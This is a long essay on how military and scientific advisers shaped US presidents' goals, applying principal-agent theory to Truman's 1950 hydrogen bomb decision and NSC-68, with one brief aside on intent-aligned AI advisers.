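# Expert advisers who shape their leaders' goals: obedience, slack and the nuclear presidency

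## What obedience and slack mean when the adviser helps to form the goal

A general who persuades a president to order 80 bombers instead of 40, and then delivers exactly 80, has obeyed the order in full. Yet the force is as large as if the president had ordered 40 and the general had built 80 anyway. US presidents faced versions of this situation throughout the nuclear age. They relied on military and scientific advisers to describe Soviet forces, draw up the available courses of action (the option set) and calculate how many weapons a task needed (the requirement). The same advisers, or the organisations they led, then carried out much of what the presidents decided. Political scientists have worked out in detail what can go wrong after a leader gives an order, but they have paid less attention to how leaders form the goals behind their orders.

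Four bodies supplied most of the advice. The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, brings the president together with the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials to settle foreign and military policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, who jointly advise the president on military matters. Strategic Air Command (SAC), part of the Air Force, ran the nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles from 1946 to 1992. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress set up in 1946, produced the nuclear weapons and had its own committee of scientific advisers.

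From the start, each of the Joint Chiefs advised the president and also led a service that wanted money and missions. Wood (2026) recounts in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* that the first secretaries of defence were too weak to control the Chiefs or check their technical advice. Congress responded in 1949 by adding a chairman, who was supposed to give the secretary independent military counsel.

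### Principals, agents and slack

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, describes any arrangement in which one party, the agent, acts for or advises another, the principal. Here the principal is usually a president. Principals delegate because they lack the time or knowledge to do the work themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge whether the agent has done it well. Slack is the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does.

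In one of the two usual forms of slack, an agent puts in too little effort. Wood's example comes from the Second World War, when Franklin Roosevelt came to prefer the British chiefs' advice because more staff studies supported their plans. Roosevelt didn't notice how thin the American work was until he could compare the two sets of advisers.

An agent may also work hard at something other than its assigned task. Economists sometimes call this second form of slack "drift". Wood writes that when the Air Force was told to plan a bombing campaign to slow a Soviet advance across Europe, it instead planned attacks on targets inside the Soviet Union because it preferred strategic bombing.

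Small amounts of either kind add up in a large organisation. Wood repeats a calculation by the economist Gordon Tullock, who imagined a hierarchy of ten levels in which people at each level obey 90 per cent of what they hear from above. People at the bottom carry out only about 35 per cent of what the leader wanted (0.9 to the tenth power).

### Working and shirking in the armed forces

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the theory to soldiers and civilians in the book *Armed Servants* (2003). He calls faithful service "working" and its opposite "shirking". His use of "shirking" differs from the everyday one, since an officer who labours day and night for a policy the civilians do not want is shirking.

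According to the summary in *Agency Theory*, an article on Feaver's model and its use in Africa, civilians want the military to do what they asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. They also want to stay in charge, which means that they make the key decisions, that these decisions are "substantive rather than nominal", that they choose which matters to leave to officers, and that the military does nothing to weaken civilian supremacy in the long run.

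Most familiar examples of shirking concern a policy that already exists. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, lists disobedience, foot-dragging and leaks to the press meant to undercut a policy or the person behind it. Inflating an estimate while the president is still deciding also counts as shirking. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, a study of how presidents handled their generals during the Iraq War, calls exaggerating the costs of an option the military dislikes a textbook case. *Agency Theory* compares the officer to a car mechanic. The owner cannot tell what is wrong with the car, and the mechanic earns more from the expensive repair. Officers have a similar incentive to overstate a threat or the costs of an operation they would rather avoid.

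However, it is hard to show that a given estimate is inflated. Civilian leaders of both parties have accused commanders of padding their figures to block a policy, but CNAS's *Risk Friction* (2017) points to a more innocent source of disagreement, which is that officers and civilians tolerate different amounts of risk. A general who asks for 80 bombers where a civilian analyst would accept 40 may be padding the figure or may sincerely think 40 too dangerous, and the number alone doesn't show which.

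Selective advice is harder still to classify, since every figure in it may be true. Feaver's criteria do not name it, but the requirement that civilian decisions be substantive covers at least the extreme case, in which the president receives three options and only one could work. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted in Blankshain's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (2020), more directly counts framing the alternatives and tailoring advice among the ways officers evade civilian authority. Feaver later leaned the same way in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015), which describes a duty to offer civilians a wider range of options than the military would prefer.

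None of this applies to an adviser who gives a complete and honest briefing and wins the argument. Feaver does not object to such an adviser. He wants officers to advise strenuously, provided that they then obey, and he thinks the republic does better "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking".

### Forty bombers or eighty

The usual measure of slack compares what the agent delivers with what the principal wants, and it takes the principal's wants as given. Suppose the president wants 40 bombers and the adviser wants 80. If the adviser builds 80 against orders, slack is 40. If the adviser first persuades the president to want 80 and then builds them, measured slack is zero, even though the country ends up with the same 80 bombers.

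A little notation shows where the missing 40 went. Let *p*₀ be the number the president wanted before hearing the advice, *p*₁ the number the president wanted afterwards, and *x* the number the agent delivered. Then

*x* − *p*₀ = (*x* − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The first bracket on the right is slack in the ordinary sense. The second is the change in what the president wanted. The sum is 40 + 0 for the disobedient officer and 0 + 40 for the persuasive one. An adviser can also do both. One who talks the president up to 60 and then quietly builds 70 produces a difference of 30, of which only 10 is slack.

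Goal shaping, meaning an agent's influence on the objectives or final goals that the principal comes to hold, makes up only part of the second bracket, because presidents also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their advisers. If news of a Soviet weapons test would have moved this president from 40 to 60 without any help, the adviser accounts for 20 of the change and the news for the other 20. Measuring goal shaping therefore requires knowing what the president would have wanted with a different adviser. No archive records this, so historians can only estimate it from earlier statements, from rival advice that the president also heard, or from the behaviour of other leaders who faced the same events.

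Always comparing the outcome with the president's first thoughts would be the wrong way to repair the measure, because the 40 may have rested on ignorance. If a surprise attack would destroy half the bombers on the ground, a president who wants 40 to survive needs 80, and an adviser who points this out has done the job well. Advice that could never change the number would be worthless. Slack can therefore be zero whether the adviser has served the president very well or been manipulative, and telling the two apart requires a separate standard for judging the advice. The same problem arises for an AI system with intent alignment, one that tries to do what its principal wants, once its advice begins to affect those wants.

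### Experts and ministers

A president could try to avoid the difficulty by settling the goal first and consulting the experts afterwards. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), still the best-known American book on the subject, comes close to recommending this. Huntington left basic policy decisions to civilians and gave officers professional autonomy in carrying them out, in return for staying out of politics. Officers could also advise, but only by reporting what alternative courses of action would mean from the military point of view.

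Leaders seldom know what they want before they know what it would involve. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) argues, against Huntington, that political leaders need to know the size of the commitment, the risks and the chance of success before they can judge whether to use force and to what end. Officers tend to ask for political guidance before they prepare options, while civilians tend to ask for options first to help them decide what guidance to give. When the options come first, the officers who write them help to form the goal.

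Max Weber, the German sociologist, had described the underlying imbalance decades earlier. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he compared the political master who faces a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert, and he thought this as true of elected presidents and parliaments as of kings. In *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations*, Bland (1999) writes that Huntington defined the modern problem of civil-military relations as the relationship between the military expert and the civilian minister. Bland adds that expertise is only half of the problem, because governments also charge the experts with executing policy, which requires them to interpret it.

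Nuclear weapons made the imbalance unusually large. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes observe that many presidents have little military experience and therefore depend on senior advisers, but no president or general had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Wood notes that wars are generally too rare to test how well military leaders have planned. Plans for an exchange of hydrogen bombs had never been tested and rested only on calculations, which came largely from the organisations whose budgets depended on them.

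Competition among advisers gives the dilettante some protection. During the Vietnam War, Wood reports, the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 servicemen when Lyndon Johnson wanted to keep the American presence small. The commandant of the Marine Corps disagreed and offered a plan that needed 5,000 marines. Johnson's inclination had not changed, but he now had another option, and he took it.

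Scholars after Feaver have tried to treat the stage before the decision separately in the theory. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, Jeffrey Donnithorne's book *Four Guardians* criticises Feaver's framework for failing to separate advising from implementing. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, adopts Donnithorne's two phases and applies them to three disputes involving the Air Force. For the advisory phase, Harnly measures the service's autonomy by how close the chosen policy came to the one it preferred. This is a reasonable way to see who got what they wanted, but it cannot show whether the Air Force changed anyone's mind, because the score would be the same if the president had agreed with the service all along.

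### Three ways to arrive at eighty

Suppose the president has heard the advice and signed an order for 80. At least three things could have happened, and they look alike from the outside.

The president may have changed a belief about means, the estimate of how many bombers it takes to deter an attack. In that case, the final goal, the thing wanted for its own sake, is still national survival, and the president still hopes to secure it through deterrence. The force of 80 bombers is an instrumental objective, wanted only for what it helps to achieve. If a later inspection showed that the airfields were safe, this president would go back to 40.

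The president may instead have changed a final goal. A leader who began by wanting the country to survive may come, after years of briefings about victory, to want the defeat of the Soviet Union for its own sake. Safe airfields would make no difference to this leader, who wants more than deterrence. Feaver's model does not easily account for this case because, as Blankshain notes, it assumes that civilians and officers generally share the basic aim of national security and disagree about means. The assumption is plausible, and if it holds, final goals should rarely change. But it may also make such changes hard to notice, because two people can mean very different things by "national security".

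The third possibility is deference, where the president still thinks 40 is enough but signs for 80 anyway. The reason may be modesty about military questions or politics. Payne reports that during the Iraq War an average of 76 per cent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, against 40 per cent for the presidency, and that in one survey 83 per cent of civilians thought a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. Under those conditions, an open quarrel with the Joint Chiefs does a president considerable harm. The political scientist Polina Beliakova treats deference as requiring some agreement between the two sides, whereas Payne examines presidents who deferred because they disagreed and wanted to avoid a fight. Only Payne's kind counts as deference here. The agent's slack is then zero when measured against what the president ordered, but 40 when measured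 against what the president wanted.

An adviser and a president can also agree because the president influenced the adviser. In stacking the deck, one of the strategies Payne documents, a president arranges for the military to recommend what the president already wants to hear. In that case, if an adviser requested 80 in a memorandum and the president then ordered 80, the match would reflect the president's influence on the adviser.

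An adviser's influence is easier to judge when adviser and president openly disagree. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver 2011) shows that George W. Bush sent additional troops to Iraq in 2007 although key commanders had recommended against it, so their advice plainly did not determine the choice. When president and adviser agree, the historian has to look at what the president said in private, whether the new number stayed in place after the argument for it had lapsed, and what happened when the adviser left or the political pressure eased. Each presidential decision from the hydrogen bomb onwards raises the question of whether the president had changed a belief or a final goal, or had only given his signature. In several cases, the surviving records do not settle it.

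## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

On 31 January 1950, after hearing expert advice both for and against a hydrogen bomb, Harry Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether it could build one. Ordinary atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. In a hydrogen bomb, which officials then called the "super", a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and designers could enlarge the explosion by adding more deuterium. The commission expected a weapon 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

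The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Until then the super had been a low priority even for Edward Teller, the physicist most committed to it. On 23 August, he put it last on a list of topics for a weapons meeting, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision.

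### The campaign for a crash programme

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made the first recorded recommendation to pursue the hydrogen bomb in a memorandum on 5 October. He wanted a commitment of talent and money comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and sent it to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman within days. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had independently reached the same conclusion, and they joined forces with Teller. Lawrence and Teller later advised Dwight Eisenhower on nuclear testing.

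Within six weeks, an inference by the physicists Lawrence and Alvarez about Soviet priorities became part of Senator McMahon's advice to Truman. On 10 October, they told McMahon they feared that the Soviet Union was giving the super top priority. They inferred this because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an authority on light elements and because a country that struggled to match American output of ordinary atomic bombs had an incentive to get the super first. A week later, McMahon warned the commission that there was "reason to fear" a top-priority Soviet programme. In November, he repeated the points about Kapitza and Soviet incentives in a long letter to Truman.

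The inference was roughly right, though nobody in Washington could have known this in October 1949. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated, and notes that their scientists knew of the possibility of a hydrogen bomb from their own work and from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

### The scientists' report

The commission's General Advisory Committee consisted of nine scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The commissioners had almost always followed its advice on technical questions. Eight members met in Washington on the last weekend of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

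The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the super within five years. It recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and studies of how to produce more fissionable material. But all eight members opposed an all-out effort to build the super.

The advisers disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted an unconditional commitment, which they hoped would set an example of restraint. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, signed a separate addendum. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge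 not to develop it. They thought that the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if another country broke the pledge.

Some committee members had changed their minds within days. On 21 October, Oppenheimer told Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the call for unconditional renunciation. Fermi had said on the Saturday of the meeting that the country must explore the super. Oppenheimer later attributed his change of position to Conant's refusal to accept the weapon, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought that without Conant the report might have favoured developing it. Conant had done much to settle the committee's recommendation before Truman heard it.

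The commissioners divided three to two, as Lilienthal (1949) reported to Truman that November in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the super "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean proposed first approaching Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. They recommended development if the approach failed or looked unlikely to produce results soon, provided that the military agreed.

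### Whether it should exist, or who would have it first

Strauss and Smyth debated the matter on a single sheet of paper, which Strauss labelled "Oversimplification". Strauss asked whether the Soviets could probably build a super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try, and Smyth wrote "yes" to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could afford to be without one. Smyth answered "I don't know" and asked whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create.

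Strauss and Smyth agreed about Soviet abilities but not about what to do. Strauss focused on who would have the weapon, while Smyth, like most of the scientists on the advisory committee, focused on what the world would be like once anyone had it. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the bomb's "very existence" would endanger humanity as a whole. McMahon wrote in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President* that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first, whereas an American lead offered some chance of safety. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later account, reports that advocates thought renunciation would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

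Each side tried to answer the other's arguments. The committee's majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reprisal for a Soviet attack with hydrogen bombs. In reply to the moral objection, McMahon asked how one hydrogen bomb differed from the many smaller bombs that had burned Hamburg and Tokyo.

McMahon also found an apparent contradiction in the scientists' case. He asked why they singled out the super if it could do no more than existing weapons, and how its military value could be doubtful if it was in a class of its own. The answer depends on the size of the targets. The area that a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the advisory committee,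 estimated in December that about 30 atomic bombs would do the same job as one super against any realistic target. He also estimated that each super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and that making its tritium, a form of hydrogen, would take reactor time that could have produced four more. After allowing for further costs, he judged that the super would still cost a half to a third as much per square mile destroyed.

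Senator McMahon's own figures were higher. He calculated that matching a super that destroyed 150 square miles would take 23 atomic bombs, and matching one that destroyed 1,000 would take 143. However, he accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles and that few other Soviet cities were as large. He also listed fleets, oil fields and troops in the field as possible targets. If few of these targets needed so large an explosion, the super could be uniquely deadly to civilians and still add little military value, so the scientists had not contradicted themselves.

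McMahon had a stronger case when he criticised the advisers for changing direction. The commission's programme had projected a hydrogen bomb by about 1958, and no one in authority had objected. Galison and Bernstein also criticise the advisory committee for never explaining why it had supported slow research since 1947 but opposed the weapon once others demanded speed.

### Scientists on strategy and generals on morality

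The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 limited the General Advisory Committee to advice on "scientific and technical matters" concerning materials, production, and research and development (quoted in Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). The committee's warning about exterminating civilian populations went well beyond that. In January 1950, the Joint Chiefs sent Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson a paper that commented on the "military views" of the committee's members, so the Pentagon evidently regarded part of the committee's report as military opinion. The implied complaint was that the scientists had strayed into strategy, although the Chiefs' paper mostly attacked their conclusions, according to Galison and Bernstein's summary.

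The scientists had a good defence for advising on more than technical matters, because the Atomic Energy Commission had asked them to. Its questions for the October meeting included whether the United States would use a hydrogen bomb, or "super", if it had one, and whether a super would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing weapons. The military had no settled answers. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the meeting that the super's chief value was "psychological". In mid-November, Robert LeBaron, who headed the committee linking the Pentagon with the commission, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it.

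Lilienthal and the other commissioners were open about going beyond their usual role. They told Truman that they would be remiss if they advised him only on cost and feasibility, and that the decision was his. Smyth acknowledged his "lack of special competence" on the broader questions.

The Chiefs also went beyond their own field. They defended the super on diplomatic and moral grounds as well as military ones, denied that they meant to destroy large cities for their own sake, and wrote that "it is war itself which is immoral". Lawrence and Alvarez had told McMahon that for the first time they feared the United States might lose a war. A rule confining experts to their speciality would have ruled out arguments made on both sides.

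Still, a physicist's reputation can lend too much weight to a guess about foreign politics. Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the super if the Americans refrained. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, after talking with Oppenheimer, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons to hope for Soviet restraint. The committee did limit this risk by putting its recommendations on the super in annexes and stating that these were not part of the report. Truman could accept its account of the technical prospects and reject its advice.

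### Seven minutes with Truman

In November, Truman appointed Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to a special committee of the National Security Council to advise him. Johnson favoured the super and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson had the deciding voice. Their first meeting, on 22 December, went so badly that Acheson avoided another for more than a month and negotiated with the other two separately.

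Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper directly to the president, without waiting for the committee to finish. The Chiefs, who had first endorsed the super in November, estimated in the paper that developing a single weapon and testing feasibility would cost $100 million to $200 million. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. By 19 January, Truman had let Acheson know that the paper made sense to him and that he wanted the committee's report soon, because the press had begun to write about the super.

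Opposition was weakening too. On 27 January, Smyth implied to McMahon's committee that he might now support the weapon, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were. Acheson drafted a recommendation to proceed. At Johnson's insistence, he removed a passage that would have explicitly deferred any decision on producing the bomb. To satisfy Lilienthal, he included a wider review of military and foreign policy, which led to the paper known as NSC-68.

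On 31 January the three men agreed on the text and took it to Truman. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman cut short Lilienthal's statement of misgivings and approved the recommendation without reading the supporting analysis. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was probably repeating Acheson's account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice.

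### What the order left open

Truman's order was narrower than the next day's headlines suggested. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he told Lilienthal to have the commission assess whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The commission and the Defense Department would jointly decide the scale and pace of the effort. Truman also forbade officials to release further information about the project without his approval. In public, he said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

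Truman had not formally decided to build a stockpile of hydrogen bombs, but he had handed decisions about the size of the programme back to the agencies that had advised him. The Defense Department wanted the weapon. Lilienthal soon left the Atomic Energy Commission, and Dean, who had opposed renouncing the weapon, later became its chairman.

The special committee had warned that a successful test under a feasibility programme would greatly increase "the pressures to produce and stockpile such weapons", in a passage reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. Without waiting for a test, Truman issued a secret order for an all-out effort in early March, according to The New York Review of Books.

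The military later used the wording of Truman's January directive to ask for a larger programme. In the memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, William Foster, the acting secretary of defence, reminded Acheson and Dean that Truman had left the scale and rate of the effort to the two agencies and had also ordered work on the means of delivery. Foster accepted that the existing programme met the directive's requirements on feasibility, but he wanted to expand it because the weapon now looked likely to work. He wrote that about 100 deliverable weapons would have the greatest possible military significance. The Joint Chiefs were already preparing "a more detailed military requirement". Foster still had to take the proposal to the special committee, so civilians kept the power to refuse it. But the Chiefs were calculating the requirement after the president had already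 committed the country to the weapon.

### How far the advice changed Truman's mind

Truman may have leaned towards the super from the start. In October he encouraged Strauss, through Souers, to press for an early decision. Galison and Bernstein write that when he tightened secrecy in November, he wanted to avoid a public debate and to decide in favour of the bomb. They call the outcome "virtually inevitable", given Truman's own inclinations, his worries about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson. The New York Review of Books essay credits the Joint Chiefs' paper with persuading him and treats the special committee's work as secondary. Truman's remark that the paper made sense fits either account, because he could have said it whether the paper changed his mind or argued well for a view he already held.

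The question about the Russians is a better clue, as it suggests that Truman wanted the super to protect the country from a Soviet one. There is no sign that his final goal had changed. The advocates were also not his only source for the belief that the Soviets could build the weapon, because the commission had told him so in November in a memorandum that all five members accepted. The two sides disagreed about whether a Soviet monopoly on the super would be intolerable while the United States still had its atomic bombs. Truman agreed with the Chiefs that it would be, but it is unknown when he first came to believe this.

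Deference is a weaker explanation. Truman was under pressure. McMahon warned him that a Democratic member of the Joint Committee was threatening to speak out in Congress, and a poll around the time of the announcement showed 73 per cent in favour of the weapon and 18 per cent against. But no private statement shows that Truman wanted to forgo the weapon and gave way. Lilienthal comes closer to deference, because he signed a recommendation that he disliked.

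Speed may not have mattered as much as the advocates believed. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still built its own weapons in time. The New York Review of Books essay accepts his technical conclusion but argues that no president could have survived the wait politically. If York is right, the advocates' account of the danger made an early start look more necessary than it was.

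The advisers' influence is easier to see in what they left undeveloped. Truman had the main elements of a ban on thermonuclear tests in writing. The commission's November memorandum mentioned Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge in one sentence, enclosed their addendum, and advised that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. The same essay's claim that nobody offered him such a ban, which would have required no inspectors on Soviet soil, is therefore slightly too strong. But no official turned these elements into a proposal that he could approve, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain how their ban would work. Oppenheimer had warned George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much dissent to be ready in time. Stalin might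 well have refused a test ban anyway.

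## NSC-68 and Truman's defence budget in 1950

On 31 January 1950, the day he ordered the hydrogen bomb study, Truman told Acheson and Johnson to "undertake a reexamination of our objectives in peace and war". He wanted to know how those objectives affected strategic plans now that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb and might acquire the hydrogen bomb. His letter did not request a larger budget. The long report he received in April, soon numbered NSC-68, called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It warned that the build-up would have to take priority over budgetary considerations, but it did not estimate the cost.

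Truman had been trying to hold defence spending down. In his January budget message (Truman Library, 1950), he forecast that spending would stay near the 1951 level for the next few years. That level was about $13 billion, and Johnson had promised Truman to keep to it.

Paul Nitze, a former investment banker, ran the review. He had just replaced George Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's office for long-range policy. His staff worked with a few Pentagon representatives and consulted outsiders, including Oppenheimer, Conant and Lawrence.

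At first, the diplomats wanted a much larger build-up than the generals did. Poole (1998) writes in an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, that Major General Truman Landon, who represented the Chiefs in the group, began with optimistic assumptions that fitted the existing budget. Nitze recalled in a 1993 lecture, printed with the National Security Council papers, that Johnson had insisted on the ceiling so often that senior officers found an increase of more than $5 billion "beyond their imaginations". After long discussion, Landon accepted the State Department's gloomier view and so did the Chiefs, which meant that Nitze had changed the minds of Truman's military advisers before the report reached Truman.

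### Soviet aims and the specialists' dissent

Nitze's group described a worldwide conflict between freedom and slavery, in which "a defeat for free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". They wrote that the Soviet Union had 175 army divisions and could overrun most of Western Europe. According to intelligence estimates in *Excerpts from NSC-68*, the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and would have 200 by mid-1954. Nitze later denied that the group had expected a war in 1954. They chose that year because the Soviet arsenal might by then be large enough to deter the United States from using its own.

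Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought the drafts exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. Bohlen argued that Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep power at home, then to keep control of their satellites, and only after that to spread communism elsewhere. This ranking mattered for the budget because leaders who put their own survival first would be less likely to risk a major war, and smaller forces might be enough to deter them.

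Nitze revised the passage but never satisfied the two men. The final text of NSC-68 follows Bohlen's order, listing the Soviet leaders' aims as keeping their hold first on the Soviet Union and second on the territories they already dominated. But NSC-68 states in the next sentence that the leaders believed this required them to extend their authority and eliminate all effective opposition. If keeping power requires expansion, Bohlen's ranking makes little practical difference.

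According to *ISSA Proceedings 1998*, Kennan wrote the fullest statement of the opposing view in an eight-page memorandum to Acheson on 17 February, but Acheson never received it. In the memorandum, Kennan acknowledged deep Soviet hostility but saw no programme of military conquest like Hitler's. Kennan also thought that a paper like NSC-68 would make policy too rigid and too military, but Acheson overruled him, according to Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*.

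The estimates of Soviet strength had weaknesses too. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), Nitze conceded on 10 March that the draft tended to overestimate Russian strength and underestimate Russian weaknesses, and said that his staff were rewriting a chapter to correct this. The figure of 175 Soviet divisions stayed in the paper. Intelligence analysts later found that only a third of them were at full strength and another third at half strength, which together had the manpower of about 88 full divisions. The rest were skeleton divisions. Nitze had taken the figure from the intelligence agencies and had not inflated it himself.

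The options presented in NSC-68 also favoured a build-up. The paper listed four courses and rejected all but the last: continuing present programmes, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, starting a preventive war, and building up strength rapidly. Llewellyn Thompson, another Soviet specialist, objected that it did not examine the present programmes to be expanded. In *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, he told Acheson that a proper survey would probably show no need for a very great increase in spending, only for a better use of the money, an option not among the four presented to Truman.

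### How Nitze and Acheson built support

Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and have it carried out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* quotes the passage and reports advice to the drafting group from Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state. Lovett wanted short "Hemingway sentences" and argued that a country able to sell every useless article known to man could sell its own story. When Smyth, the atomic energy commissioner, told the group that the draft lacked "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", Nitze answered that a speech for the president might be a better place for one.

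Nitze gave conflicting accounts of NSC-68's intended audience. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press), he acknowledged at a seminar with Acheson in 1953, after both had left office, that he had wanted to start a political campaign for more defence money. He added that only one per cent of the information in the paper needed to be secret. Forty years later he said that the drafters had written for the president and senior officials and had left addressing the public for later. The earlier account fits the minutes better, since the group spent much of its time on how to win over the public. But the government kept the paper secret until 1975, so in practice its strong language influenced officials.

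Nitze also explained in 1953 why the paper gave no cost. His group had concluded that the country needed to spend "of the order of magnitude of fifty billion dollars a year" on defence and related security programmes. If they had written this down, he said, "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get". In 1993 he put the military part at about $40 billion and said instead that Acheson had wanted the government to choose a policy before dealing with how to carry it out. Both reasons may be true. Nitze believed that the country could afford the spending, and Leon Keyserling, acting head of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, agreed, provided that the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials.

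Truman noticed that NSC-68 omitted the cost of its proposed build-up and asked for it within days. But the omission had helped win the signatures he saw, because officials could endorse a build-up without endorsing a tripling of the military budget. Whether withholding a cost like this is disloyal depends on what a leader is entitled to expect from an adviser.

Secrecy helped Nitze bypass Johnson. He classified the paper top secret and marked parts of it "Restricted Data", a category for information about atomic weapons. According to Cornell University Press, he did this mainly to keep the draft from Johnson. The secrecy was incomplete, since Johnson's own assistant, Major General James Burns, belonged to the group. Poole also blames Johnson for not keeping up with the work.

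The two sides met on 22 March. Earlier that day, Nitze and Acheson had planned for Acheson to open by stressing that the White House had ordered the study, and for Nitze and Landon then to present it together. Johnson, who had been too busy to read the two-page summary, complained that this was the fourth time the State Department had confronted him with papers he had not read. When Nitze began to outline the conclusions, Johnson banged his fist on the table and refused to hear them. He accused the diplomats of already having written a press release announcing that the two departments agreed on higher spending, but they denied it. The meeting broke up after 14 minutes. When Truman heard what had happened, he telephoned Acheson, outraged at Johnson's behaviour, and told the group to carry on.

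The group then collected endorsements. The Joint Chiefs gave theirs on 5 April, and the civilian heads of the three services also approved. Johnson signed last, and Nitze thought he still disagreed but "knew when he was beaten". Nitze and Acheson had isolated the official who was defending Truman's own budget policy. Truman knew about the group, though, and had encouraged it in March when he could have stopped it.

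### What the budget figures count

The historian Ernest May, quoted in the notes from Northern Virginia Community College, contrasts $13 billion for the military in the 1950 budget with $60 billion in the 1951 budget. Amounts close to both appear in the budget records, but the larger one belongs to fiscal year 1952. That fiscal year began in July 1951, so Truman requested the money in the spring of 1951.

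The records also use two measures. New obligational authority is permission to commit money, for example by signing a contract for aircraft. Expenditure is what the government pays out during the year. In January 1951, Time's *The Cost of Security* reported that much of the new money would be committed to arms orders and paid out later. The first row of the table below comes from Poole, and the others come from Truman's (1951) *Letter to the Speaker Transmitting the Budget for the Military Functions*.

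| Fiscal year and date of figures | New obligational authority | Expected expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 1951, as of January 1950 | $12.8 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 1951, as of April 1951 | $47.6 billion | $19.4 billion |
| 1952, as of April 1951 | $60.7 billion | $39.5 billion |

Defence budget authority for fiscal 1951 nearly quadrupled, but expected spending rose by less than half. The Council on Foreign Relations' figure of $58 billion for US defence spending that year is therefore far too high.

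Fiscal 1952 is the best measure of how much Truman's plans changed, because figures for the same three services exist from before and after. In March 1950, Johnson set a tentative ceiling of $12.2 billion in new spending authority for the Army, Navy and Air Force. In April 1951, Truman asked Congress for $55.7 billion for them, more than four and a half times as much.

### The paper and the Korean War

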